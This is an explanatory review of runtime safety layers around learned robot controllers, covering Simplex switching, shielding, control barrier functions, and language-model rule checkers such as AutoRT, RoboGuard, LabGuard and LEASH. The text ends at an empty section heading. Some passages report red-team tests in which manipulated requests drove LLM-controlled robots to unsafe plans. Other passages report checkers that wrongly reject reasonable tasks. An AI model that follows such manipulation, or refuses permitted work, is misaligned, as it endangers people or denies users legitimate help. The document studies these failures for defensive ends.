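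Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, treat Simplex as one form of runtime assurance, which means checking and correcting an unverified controller while the machine is running. A system of this kind works as follows:

1. The main controller, which may be a neural network, sends a command.
2. A monitor checks how close the machine is to the boundary.
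3. If there is enough room, the command goes to the motors unchanged.
4. If the boundary is near, a switch gives the motors to a backup controller, for example one that brakes to a standstill.
5. The main controller gets the motors back once a release condition holds.

Engineers have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup, and they do not need to repeat that work each time developers retrain a learned model.

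If the release condition lets the main controller resume as soon as the machine is safe, the controller may steer straight back to the boundary and trigger the switch again. This rapid switching, or "chatter", wears out motors and jolts passengers. A latched system avoids this by keeping the backup in control for longer, for instance until the machine reaches a particular position or a person resets it.

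### Where the boundary lies

A robot can be doomed to crash before it has touched anything. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The boundary therefore has to depend on speed as well as distance. Solving the excavator's stopping-distance formula for speed, with no reaction time, gives the highest safe speed for a machine that brakes at a rate *a* and has a free distance *d* ahead:

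*v*_max = √(2 × *a* × *d*)

With 2 metres of free space and braking of 1 m/s², this gives √(2 × 1 × 2) = 2 metres per second. If the brakes take hold only after 0.2 seconds, the robot uses up some of the distance at full speed, and the limit comes from:

0.2 × *v* + *v*² / 2 = 2, so *v* ≈ 1.8 metres per second

At 1.9 metres per second, the robot would need almost 2.2 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle.

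Engineers can compute the boundary of the safe states in advance if the machine is simple. For a complicated machine, the monitor can instead repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state and switch to it when it would only just succeed. This avoids mapping every safe state, but longer manoeuvres make the forecast more sensitive to noise.

### In service on the F-16

The best evidence for switching comes from a fighter aircraft whose main controller was a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force had introduced in 2014, then rolled the wings level and pulled up. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

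Its developers required it first to do no harm, second not to interfere, and only third to prevent collisions. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To avoid this, the developers had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They then set the system to act later than an alert pilot would, with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

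The system also stays inactive if a part it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit might cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The Bristol rule does the opposite and intervenes, stopping a wheeled robot when its sensors are in doubt.

The F-16's success doesn't transfer directly to a robot arm. The aircraft has one manoeuvre that works in most dives, and its pilots practise it, but an arm reaching between cups may need a different escape manoeuvre each time.

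### Blocking actions that could lead to a forbidden state

Shielding restricts which actions a controller may choose. Researchers often use the term for filters in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Basic shielding uses a model with a limited number of states and actions, like the games that the Toulouse group solved to compute safety rules.

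Suppose a robot drives along a row of floor tiles towards a staircase. It can move 0, 1 or 2 tiles per step and change its speed by at most one tile per step. The designer works backwards from the staircase:

1. Falling down the stairs is forbidden.
2. On the last tile before the stairs, a robot that arrived at speed 2 can only slow to 1, so it will fall. The designer marks this state as lost.
3. Three tiles from the stairs, a robot at speed 2 would reach that lost state if it kept its speed. The shield blocks "keep speed" there.
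4. "Slow down" leads to a state from which the robot can still stop, so the shield allows it.

A rule that checked only the next tile would have allowed the blocked action, because the robot wouldn't have fallen immediately. One step later, no action could have prevented a fall.

If the floor is slippery or people can step in the way, an action may have several outcomes, and the shield blocks the action if any of them leads to a lost state. Designers can have the shield give the controller a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or let the controller choose and have the shield replace an unsafe action with a safe one. Either way, the controller can still choose when several actions are safe.

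The method suits a robot that moves on tiles better than it suits an arm. An arm with seven joints has a position and a speed for each joint. Dividing each of these 14 quantities into only ten ranges gives 10¹⁴ states, far too many to check one by one.

### Changing a command as little as possible

A control barrier function avoids the list of states by measuring safety as a number. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, use one to filter the commands of a vision-language-action model. They define the safe set as:

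*C* = { *x* : *h*(*x*) ≥ 0 }

Here *x* is the state of the robot and the obstacle, and *h* is the barrier function, which is positive when the robot has room to spare, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. *C* is the set of all safe states. At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

choose *u* to minimise ‖*u* − *u*_model‖²

subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α × *h*(*x*)

In this problem, *u*_model is the command from the learned model, *u* is the command that the filter will send instead, and ‖*u* − *u*_model‖² is the squared size of the difference between them. The term d*h*/d*t* is how fast the safety margin changes under *u*. The gain α, a positive number per second, sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. (The general theory allows other functions of *h* in place of α × *h*.)

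If the learned controller's command meets the condition, the filter passes it unchanged. At the boundary of the safe set, the margin *h* is zero, so it may not shrink any further. A robot that starts inside the safe set therefore stays there, as long as the model of its motion is correct.

Suppose a robot is 1.0 metre from an obstacle and must keep at least 0.5 metres away. Then *h* = 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. If it approaches at speed *v*, the margin shrinks at that speed, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v*. With a gain of 1 per second, the condition becomes:

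−*v* ≥ −1 × 0.5, so *v* ≤ 0.5 metres per second

If the model outputs a speed of 0.8 metres per second, the filter sends 0.5. At 0.75 metres from the obstacle, the limit falls to 0.25 metres per second, so the robot slows gradually as it approaches.

The gain has a large effect. Hu and colleagues use 10 instead of 1. With that gain, the filter in the same example would allow 0.8 metres per second until the robot was 0.58 metres from the obstacle, and then require it to slow at 8 m/s². A robot that brakes at only 1 m/s² needs 0.32 metres to stop from that speed and has only 0.08 metres left. The simple condition assumes that the robot reaches any requested speed at once. That may be reasonable for a light arm, but a heavy vehicle needs a barrier function that includes its braking distance.

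A barrier filter can leave the harmless part of a command unchanged, which a switching filter cannot. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a test in which a real robot arm moved a bag whose contents could spill. Without a filter, the arm always lifted the bag and spilled it. A switching filter prevented most of the lifting but also left the arm little freedom to move the bag along the table. The barrier filter removed the unsafe part of the commands and let the arm slide the bag across.

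A simple distance can't measure how close a bag is to spilling, so the filter had to learn its barrier function from data. To work well, it needed examples from both the ordinary controller and a safe one. The boundary it learned may therefore be wrong in situations the examples didn't cover.

Electronic Design's *The Case for a Safety-First Foundation in Embodied AI* (2025) describes a 2024 flight test in which barrier-function software kept the pilots of an X-62A, a US Air Force research aircraft, within limits on altitude, position and g-force. The article's author runs the company that sells the software, and he gives no figures.

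### Four filters around learned robot controllers

Hu and colleagues tested their filter on π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model, with a simulated arm moving household objects. A second AI model identifies the obstacle that seems most dangerous, and the filter encloses that obstacle and the gripper in ellipsoids and keeps the two apart. The filter in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the entire arm and any object it holds. The filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) covers the gripper, wrist and forearm and tracks an obstacle as it moves.

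*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for a real arm working next to people. The filter changes only the arm's speed along its path, not the path itself.

| Test | Safety problem | Without filter | With filter | Task success without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, simulated Franka arm | Runs with a collision | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
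| Wilkinson and colleagues, same tasks, different scoring | Runs with a collision | 76.9% | 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
| Agarwal, simulated Franka arm | Runs that disturbed the hazard | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
| Agarwal, real SO-101 arm | Runs that touched the hazard | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 → 11 of 16 |
| Römer and colleagues, real Franka arm near people | Time in an unsafe state | 56% | 0% | 79% → 80% |

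All the filters made the robots much safer, and most reduced task success only slightly on average. In the test by Hu and colleagues, success rose, because an unfiltered arm often knocked over an obstacle that then blocked the object it was meant to pick up. But on long tasks with several stages, success fell from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent.

Wilkinson and colleagues also tested the filter from Hu's group under their own scoring. Its collision rate was three times that of their full-body filter (27.0 against 8.8 per cent), but it completed more tasks (68.1 against 55.5 per cent). The share of runs that finished the task without a collision was about the same (54.4 against 52.1 per cent), so the stricter full-body filter mostly turned runs with a collision into runs that didn't finish. An unfinished task may be about as bad as a collision with crockery, but it is clearly better than a collision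 with a person.

The figures also depend on how harm is measured. In Agarwal's simulation, a run counted as a collision if the hazard moved by more than a millimetre, even if the arm hadn't touched it. When only runs with recorded contact were counted, the rate fell from 53.9 to 13.2 per cent. In the real tests, the arm did jobs such as putting a sugar cube into a cup while someone carried a bottle or box across its path. The result is encouraging, but there were only 16 runs each way, and a person can't move an obstacle in exactly the same way twice.

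### Slowing down next to a person

The filter of Römer and colleagues is close to Simplex, with braking as the backup. The learned controller produces a batch of several movements at a time, and the filter turns them into one continuous path. It then repeats these steps many times a second:

1. It plans a short movement along the path, followed by a full stop on the same path.
2. It works out every place the person could reach in that time, given limits on how fast people move and how wrong the sensors can be.
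3. If the arm and the person cannot meet, or can meet only gently, the arm carries out the short movement.
4. Otherwise, it carries out the last stop that passed the check.

The arm therefore always has a checked way to stop. The researchers tested the filter on three jobs: sorting blocks while a person took some of them, taking a block from a person's hand, and putting a fork into a mouth. Most runs used a learned controller trained only for the job being tested, but the handover tests also included SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model. SmolVLA succeeded in 77 per cent of runs without the filter and 80 per cent with it, over 30 runs each.

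The unfiltered arm was in an unsafe state 56 per cent of the time, meaning that a person making the worst possible movement could have collided with it too hard, not that it was hitting people. For the measured feeding runs, the team used a printed face instead of a person because the energy limit near the eye was only 0.001 joules. If the moving parts had an effective mass of 3 kilograms, assumed here only for illustration, the arm would have to stay below about 2.6 centimetres per second to stay within that limit.

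### When a correction leads somewhere unfamiliar

On the sorting job, Römer and colleagues also tried a barrier-function filter that steered the arm away from the person. The success rate was 43 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for their own filter and 77 per cent without one. The detours took the arm to places that were missing from the training recordings, and the controller often couldn't return to the task. Braking avoids this because the arm stays on a familiar path. Their controller also receives no information about the arm's speed, so its inputs look the same whether the arm is moving slowly or quickly.

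Braking only helps if the obstacle eventually leaves. If a box stands on the path, the arm has to go around it or give up. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested this case with a real Franka arm and an obstacle that blocked the direct route in every run. They trained π0.5 on 200 recordings of people steering the arm and varied what the recordings showed. The results for putting a sponge into a basket, over 20 runs each, were:

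| Training recordings | Filter | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route only | No | 0% | 30% |
| Direct route only | Yes | 100% | 5% |
| Direct and varied routes, no obstacle in the way | Yes | 100% | 65% |
| Direct routes and detours around obstacles | Yes | 100% | 75% |

With the ordinary recordings, the filter prevented every collision, but the robot completed only one run in 20. Using more varied recordings solved most of this problem without increasing their number. No obstacle was needed for the recordings in the third row, because the person only had to take curved or sideways routes to the basket. Varied recordings also helped across tasks. Adding sponge detours to ordinary recordings of closing a drawer raised success on the drawer from 5 to 65 per cent.

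How much a filter reduces task success depends on the model. With GR00T N1.5, another vision-language-action model, the filter alone left success on the sponge task about the same (35 per cent without it, 40 with it) but reduced success on the drawer task from 70 to 40 per cent. A developer who adds a filter therefore has to measure task success again with the filter running.

### Training with the filter switched on

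In 2012 the Bristol group suggested that a controller could learn from its blocked requests. During reinforcement learning, a filter can prevent damage while the controller tries out bad actions, and the controller can learn to avoid commands that trigger the filter. Hobbs and colleagues describe filtering as one of two usual approaches to safe reinforcement learning. The other changes the training goal so that risky behaviour scores worse.

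What the controller learns from an intervention depends on the reward. In the barrier example, requests for 0.8 and 0.5 metres per second both move the robot at 0.5. If the reward depends only on the movement, both requests receive the same reward, so training does not favour the lower one. The controller may learn to request 0.8 every time, in which case the robot will drive at 0.8 if the filter later fails.

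Developers can discourage this by subtracting a penalty from the training reward for each correction, for instance in proportion to the 0.3 metres per second that the filter removed. But if the penalty is too high, the robot may learn to stay well away from any place where the filter might act, even if its work is there.

The experiments with vision-language-action models provide only indirect evidence about these effects, because the researchers added the filters after training. The closest evidence that a controller can learn from corrections comes from Huang and colleagues, whose varied recordings resemble the detours that a filter causes. Without the filter, π0.5 avoided the obstacle in 80 per cent of sponge runs after training on varied routes and in 65 per cent after training on detours. After training on ordinary recordings, it hit the obstacle every time.

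These controllers still needed the filter, because without it they avoided the obstacle in only 50 and 35 per cent of runs in unfamiliar situations. But they had never trained with a filter, so these results cannot show that they had learned to rely on one. A direct test would be to train one copy of a controller with the filter and another without it, then remove the filter and compare their collisions. Until developers have done this for a particular robot, they shouldn't treat good results with the filter running as evidence that the controller itself has become safer.

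Learning from corrections also faces a practical obstacle. In Agarwal's system, the model sends ten commands at a time, covering about half a second of movement, and gets no information about the filter's changes until it produces the next batch. Agarwal suggests feeding the corrections back to the model so it can plan a new route.

### Where the guarantees stop

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if the system has picked the right obstacle and the ellipsoids fully enclose both the obstacle and the gripper. In practice, 31 per cent of their filtered runs had a collision. They trace these collisions mainly to misidentified obstacles, inaccurate positions and ellipsoids that were too small. Some came from parts of the arm that the filter didn't cover.

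Better perception would not remove every error. In one of Agarwal's simulated conditions, the filter received the hazard's exact shape and movement, but the arm still disturbed the hazard in 18.4 per cent of runs. The elbow and upper arm had no protection, and the filter used an approximate model of how the arm's joints would carry out a command. Engineers can allow for errors in the model by setting a limit on their size and requiring the robot to stay safe under any error within that limit. This shrinks the safe set, so the robot has less room to work.

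Wilkinson and colleagues write that even noiseless sensing cannot protect against obstacles that the cameras never see or objects that slip in the gripper after the arm picks them up. A mistaken label can also make protection fail. In six of 624 runs in one of Agarwal's tests, the system gave the hazard a plausible but wrong name and protected a different object, a failure too rare to show up in the average.

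For tasks that require contact, Wilkinson and colleagues remove the target object from the filter's map, so the filter no longer protects it. In simulation, some runs failed because the model tried to pick up something that the filter blocked it from touching. The energy limits of Römer and colleagues are better suited to contact with people, but they require measured injury thresholds for each body part and tool shape. Neither a distance limit nor an energy limit can distinguish a full cup from an empty one; that requires rules about meaning and context.

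Sometimes no command satisfies the barrier condition, such as when an obstacle approaches faster than the arm can move away. The optimisation problem then has no solution, and the designer has to decide what the robot does instead. Agarwal's software carries out the model's original command and records the event, so it has the same weakness as a gate that stays open when the safety layer crashes. Braking would usually be a better default, though the obstacle may still hit a stationary arm.

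Finally, the computation needed grows quickly with the number of joints and the detail of the surroundings. Hobbs and colleagues write that methods for finding the safe set in advance generally don't scale to complex machines, and that the sets they find may be much smaller than necessary. Wilkinson and colleagues compute their barrier function while the robot works, from a three-dimensional grid of the space around it. On a powerful graphics card, an update took 6.5 milliseconds with 3-centimetre cells and 262 milliseconds with 1-centimetre cells. A person at walking pace covers about 37 centimetres in 262 milliseconds. Using the fine grid only around the task and the coarse one elsewhere reduced the time to 8.5 milliseconds. The arm can then work precisely between objects on the table, but it has to keep a wider margin from everything outside the fine grid.

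## Safety rules written in ordinary language

A barrier filter can steer a robot arm around a bowl of water, but it would not stop the arm from putting a phone into the bowl, because the arm hits nothing, moves slowly and pushes gently. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recorded a real arm doing this while controlled by Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose AI model. A robot could also stay within every limit on distance and speed while setting a hot pan down on paper or parking in front of a fire exit.

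In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) use "semantic safety" to mean protection against hazards that come from what objects are and what state they are in, such as a soft toy on a hot stove or peanuts served to someone with a nut allergy. Most people would call the rules against such hazards common sense, but nobody can list them all, and the right action depends on the situation. For example, a demolition robot may pick up a chainsaw, but a robot butler clearing the dinner table should not.

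People write safety rules for each other in ordinary language, which language models can now read. Engineers have used these models either to judge tasks or actions directly against the written rules or to translate the rules into formal constraints that conventional software enforces.

### A constitution for choosing tasks

An early system of the first kind was AutoRT, from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, sent wheeled robots with one arm around four office buildings for seven months to collect training data. More than 20 robots worked at once, and together they made about 77,000 attempts at tasks they had chosen themselves:

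1. A model that interprets images described the scene in words.
2. A language model read the description and a list of rules, the "robot constitution", and proposed tasks.
3. The language model read the rules again and either accepted each task or rejected it with a reason.
4. The robot attempted one of the accepted tasks, using a learned controller, a simple script or a person's remote control.

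The constitution began with a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The team dropped the clause about allowing harm through inaction, and they ranked the robot's own protection above obedience because people were likely to ask for things that would damage the robots. Under the other, more practical rules, the robots were to avoid tasks that involved people, animals, sharp or electrical objects, or anything heavier than a book, as well as tasks that required two arms.

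This is a permission scheme, but it only covers the choice of task. Once the arm was moving, the constitution had no further effect.

In a sample of 259 proposed tasks, the team judged 31 unsafe or impossible. The second reading rejected 17 of these, along with 28 of the 228 acceptable tasks, so the share of acceptable tasks rose only from 88 to 93 per cent. The 14 bad tasks that got through were all meant for remote control, and the human operators refused them. Losing good tasks matters little when a robot is only collecting data, but a household robot that refused one reasonable request in eight would be frustrating to use.

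The team also set up five scenes with people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals, and compared results with and without the rules:

| When the model read the constitution | Safe and feasible tasks |
|---|---|
| Never | 9 of 50 (18%) |
| When proposing tasks | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| When proposing and when filtering | 25 of 30 (83%) |

The rules made a large difference, but one in six of the tasks that passed both readings was still unsuitable. The second reading also rejected ten suitable tasks. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that putting rules in a prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them.

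A hand-written constitution also leaves out hazards its authors didn't think of, so Sermanet and colleagues generated rules from edited photographs and hospital injury reports. For instance, a model might add a small child to a picture of a robot at work, then write a rule to prevent the resulting danger. Automatically amending one constitution raised the model's agreement with human judgements from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. The highest agreement with any constitution was 84.3 per cent. These figures measure answers to questions about scenes, not a robot's actions.

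### From a written rule to a formula

RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, uses a language model only to translate the rules. It checks the plans of a wheeled robot whose task controller is also a language model. A rule against blocking fire exits would go through these steps (the place names are invented):

1. The designer writes "do not block emergency exits".
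2. The robot's map lists the places it can drive to and the objects near them. It shows an exit door next to a place called region_7.
3. The guard's language model reads the rule, the map and the robot's list of commands. It works out that a robot standing in region_7 would block the door, and writes a formula.
4. Ordinary software turns the formula into a table of states and runs the proposed plan through it, one command at a time.

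The formula uses the same logic as the Safe-ROS rule:

G (goto(region_7) → F ¬goto(region_7))

Whenever the robot goes to region_7, it must eventually go somewhere else. A plan that ends at the door fails, but a plan to inspect the door and then drive back to the corridor passes. If the robot must never enter region_7, the formula is G ¬goto(region_7).

The team proved that the last step never lets through a plan that breaks the formulas. There is no comparable proof for the translation, so if the language model picks the wrong region, the software will enforce the wrong formula. As in Safe-ROS, the formula also sets no time limit, so a robot could stand in front of the exit for an hour, provided its plan moved it on afterwards.

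The tests concentrated on deliberate misuse, which the team considered the worst case. They covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking exits and driving into people:

| Test | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe plans carried out, plain harmful requests (simulation) | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Unsafe plans carried out, manipulated requests (simulation) | 92.3% | 2.3% |
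| Unsafe plans carried out, manipulated requests (real robot) | 100% | 0% |
| Harmless tasks completed (both settings) | 100% | 100% |

The robot's planner refused nearly all the plain requests by itself, so the guard mattered mainly when someone had manipulated the request. The guard resists manipulation because its language model never reads the user's instructions. Even when the attacker could see the guard's internal workings, the rate in simulation rose only to 5.2 per cent.

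The real robot faced only 35 manipulated requests, so the result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8 per cent. The perfect score on harmless tasks can't show how often the guard would block a useful task that came close to breaking a safety rule, because the tasks tested, such as inspecting a plant and finding somewhere to sit, were far from breaking one.

The failures came from the translation. Some tests, for example, required the model to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In one set of simulated tests, 4.3 per cent of the attacks succeeded. With the same rules and enforcement software, the rate rose to 12.8 per cent when the team stopped the model from reasoning step by step before it wrote the formulas, and to 25.7 per cent when they also made its output more random.

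RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. In one run, the map contained no people at first, so the guard generated no rule about them. It added a rule after the robot detected someone.

### Translating laboratory rules in advance

RoboGuard translates its rules while the robot is working. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, do this beforehand, so no language model has to run while the robot moves. Their system is for chemistry robots and has run only in simulation. One of its rules is "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations", which becomes:

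| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of rule | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions it applies to | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | The receiving container must not already hold an incompatible substance |
| Severity | High |
| Intervention | Block |

A program then turns these fields into a small monitor. Before each pour, the monitor looks up what both containers hold and blocks the pour if the two substances are incompatible. The original sentence names only one chemical, so the other must come from context. A chemist could spot a mistake in this table much more easily than in a formula, and before the robot starts work.

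The translator is a small language model. The team reworded 203 rules to produce 812 examples, then trained the model on some and tested it on the rest. When tested on rules from a type of source left out of training, such as safety manuals, the model reproduced the exact condition only 23.1 per cent of the time on average. It was much better at identifying which actions a rule applies to, scoring 79.4 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly added actions. Yang and colleagues argue that identifying the actions matters more, because once the right monitor is active, its code supplies much of the remaining detail.

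LabGuard's monitors were tested on 70 dangerous and 30 harmless scenarios. Of the dangerous ones, 7 counted as caught without LabGuard, 41 with it, and 54 when people wrote the translations. Translation errors therefore account for 13 of LabGuard's 29 misses. The other 16 involved dangers that none of its monitor types covered, such as reactions that give off heat, so a better translator would not have helped.

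LabGuard also raised seven false alarms in 30 harmless scenarios, which is a high rate. It interfered much less on ordinary simulated laboratory tasks, changing at most 0.5 per cent of control steps without reducing task success.

The paper's main result is that unsafe events fell from 39.5 to 23.8 per cent when a trained translator replaced an untrained one. This does not measure the effect of adding a guard to an unguarded robot. The simulator also gives the monitors the exact contents and temperature of every container. A real laboratory robot would have to determine these itself, and a correctly translated rule could fail if a flask were unlabelled.

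### How current models perform

General-purpose models have had trouble following physical safety rules. *ARC* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, on which three models from 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, each broke at least 30 per cent of the constraints for a particular robot body. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, July 2026) reports that Google's new robot-reasoning model did better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people. The model also halted a humanoid when someone came near and let it resume once the area was clear.

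Zhu and colleagues tested how robots behave when current models control them, using RoboRisk, a benchmark of 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real arm. In one task, the model has to put a hot iron on an ironing board where a shirt is lying. In another, a user asks the robot to hand over a pan that has just been on the heat. A run counts as harmful even if it only comes close to causing damage, for instance by carrying a knife over someone's hand.

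The team also built a safety layer called LEASH, in which a fast AI model scores how safe each proposal is under a policy of 13 rules in plain language. LEASH checks the task before planning starts, each action before it begins, and each pour or opening of the gripper during longer movements. If it rejects an action, the main model has to find another.

| Model controlling the robot | Harmful runs, simulation | Harmful runs, real arm | Safe successes, real arm |
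|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% → 0% | 15.4% → 0% | 69.2% → 84.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% → 1.4% | 38.5% → 0% | 46.2% → 84.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% → 5.8% | 15.4% → 0% | 61.5% → 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 23.1% → 0% | 53.8% → 84.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% → 12.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | 76.9% → 38.5% | 23.1% → 53.8% |

(Each arrow runs from the result without LEASH to the result with it. Refusing a harmful task counts as a safe success.)

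The improvement is large, but each result on the real arm comes from only 13 runs, and a true harm rate of about 20 per cent could still produce no harm in 13 runs. The unprotected models were also not given the policy, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the checks from that of giving the model the rules. Both seem to have mattered. The first check stopped about half of the simulated tasks that were harmful from the outset, and the two strongest GPT models refused the rest.

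The four models that caused no harm with LEASH all failed the same two tasks on the real arm: moving a cleaver past a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. They also failed both tasks without LEASH, although GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined such tasks in simulation. The Dream API, a commercial robot controller, was even more cautious. On 13 simulated tasks, each run three times, it caused no harm but completed the task safely in only 28.2 per cent of runs. A low harm rate is therefore of little use in judging a robot unless the tests also measure its permissiveness.

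### What a learned checker gives up

A fixed rule always gives the same answer for the same readings, and engineers can sometimes prove that the answer is right, whereas a learned checker has an error rate. In simulation with the two strongest GPT models, more than 99.9 per cent of the actions that LEASH approved were safe. At that rate, a robot that needed 1,000 approvals a day could carry out up to one unsafe action a day. The error rate may be higher in a kitchen unlike the ones in the tests, or with a weaker model that proposes more unsafe actions.

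The checker may also miss the same hazards as the model it checks. RoboGuard's planner and translator both used GPT-4o. Keeping the user's words away from the translator protects it from manipulation, but if GPT-4o fails to recognise that a parked robot would block a door, both parts may miss the danger. In AutoRT, the task proposals and the filter relied on the same written description of the scene, so neither could account for a knife missing from the description. LEASH reduces the risk of such common-cause failures by using a different model for its checks, though that model still uses the same cameras as the planner.

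Checking meaning is also slow. When Zhu and colleagues used GPT-6 Luna as the checker, each check took about 20 seconds, long enough for a person to walk 28 metres, and a task needed ten or more checks. The faster model added about four seconds to a four-minute run, but its judgement was less precise. GPT-6 Astra caused no harm with either checker, but it succeeded safely in 88.4 per cent of simulated runs with the slow one and 80.8 per cent with the fast one. Even the fast model checks an action only before it starts or at a few set moments, whereas the motion filters for robot arms check continuously.

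An approved action can still go wrong when the robot carries it out. Some of the remaining harm with Grok 4.7 came from unsteady movement. In the real trials, the arm hit the table and its own wrist camera. Rules about phones and water don't prevent this, so designers keep a physical safety layer underneath.

AutoRT's robots stopped moving if the force on their joints exceeded a limit, and each had an emergency stop button. At least one person kept the robots in sight unless the team had fenced off the workspace. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* likewise recommends combining a reasoning model that judges meaning with hardware-specific low-level controllers that prevent collisions and limit force.

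Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares safety layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover. This works only if the holes are in different places. A force limit meets that condition well because it depends on how hard the arm is pushing, not on whether a model has understood the scene. A robot that also relies on a language model such as Gemini Robotics ER 2 to notice people nearby still needs a separate sensor to stop it when the model misses someone.

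## The case for fixed rules around learned behaviour, and the objections

A limit on joint force works the same way whether a script, a person or a neural network is moving the arm. The general case for putting fixed rules around learned behaviour builds on this:

1. Nobody can fully specify what a learned controller will do, or inspect how it decides.
2. Testing cannot show that such a controller causes serious accidents only very rarely.
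3. Engineers can specify, inspect and test a small separate safety layer thoroughly.
4. The robot's safety should therefore rest on the layer, not on the controller.

Seward and colleagues at Lancaster made a version of this argument in 1996 for LUCIE, an excavator with hand-written digging rules. They classed the behaviour of such robots as non-deterministic, partly because users might "train" a machine for new tasks after buying it. The manufacturer could not know in advance what the retrained software would do, so an independent safety manager had to permit or block its actions. They called this approach "behaviourist" because the safety manager checks what the robot does, regardless of how the software reached its decision. The argument therefore also applies to neural networks.

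In 2012 Woodman and colleagues concluded that controllers "do not necessarily need to be fault free" for the robot to be safe. Developers would then have more freedom to change the controller, and could test the safety layer separately and perhaps reuse it on other hardware. Their evidence was a single command deliberately inserted in simulation, which is an illustration of the claim and only a weak test of it.

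The first premise is true of today's learned controllers, but they differ from older software only in degree. Nobody wrote a complete specification for digging a trench either. However, an engineer who found a fault in one of LUCIE's seventy rules could edit that rule and see which others it affected, whereas a developer who finds a fault in a neural network usually has to retrain it, then check whether anything else has changed.

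### What accident-free hours can prove

The second premise rests on a short calculation. Suppose serious accidents happen independently, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of having none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). An accident-free test rules out a given rate with 95 per cent confidence if a robot with that rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing:

e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3 / *T*

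To show that a robot has no more than one serious accident per million hours, its developers need three million hours without one. A single robot running day and night would take 342 years to reach that total, and a fleet of 100 would take almost three and a half. If one accident happens, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. Even if Agility's humanoids had no serious accident in their reported 65,000 hours, that would only show a rate below about one in 22,000 hours, and those robots worked behind barriers.

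Retraining weakens this evidence further. If a company retrains its controller every month, a fleet of 100 robots collects about 73,000 hours with each version, enough to show a rate below one in 24,000 hours. The earlier hours are still some evidence if the new version behaves much like the old one, but the company would have to know how similar the two are, and under the first premise it cannot fully find out.

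The calculation also assumes that the test resembles the robot's later work. A million simulated hours are easy to run, but they provide little evidence of how the robot will behave in a kitchen that the simulation represents badly. Not every robot needs such a low rate, though. A light arm that can only bump people gently needs much less evidence than an excavator.

### Why a small layer is easier to test

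With a safety layer in place, an accident requires two failures. The controller has to send a dangerous command, and the layer has to let it through:

accident rate = rate of dangerous commands × chance that the layer misses one

Suppose a controller sends one dangerous command every 100 hours and the safety layer misses one in 10,000 of them. The robot then has one accident per million hours. Developers can estimate how often the controller sends dangerous commands in a few thousand hours of operation, because they will see dozens of them. Showing that the layer misses no more than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a miss, by the same calculation as before. Engineers can send dangerous commands deliberately, so at one trial a minute they would finish in 500 hours. They can also prove some properties of a simple layer without any trials.

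After retraining, the developers only have to measure again how often the controller sends dangerous commands. But if the new version sends them ten times as often, the robot will have ten times as many accidents, even though the safety layer hasn't changed. The argument's conclusion is therefore too strong. The controller can have faults, as Woodman's group wrote, but the number of faults still matters.

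The multiplication also assumes that the layer is no more likely to fail when the controller does. Suppose one dangerous command in 100 occurs because a camera shared by the controller and the layer doesn't show a person. The layer misses all of these commands, so the robot has an accident about every 10,000 hours, a hundred times as often as calculated. The 30,000 trials would not reveal the problem if the camera worked in all of them.

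The argument also doesn't show that the safety layer's rules cover the ways the robot can cause harm, or that the layer can detect when those rules apply. Its premises show only that the layer is easier to check than a learned controller.

### Hazards that nobody wrote down

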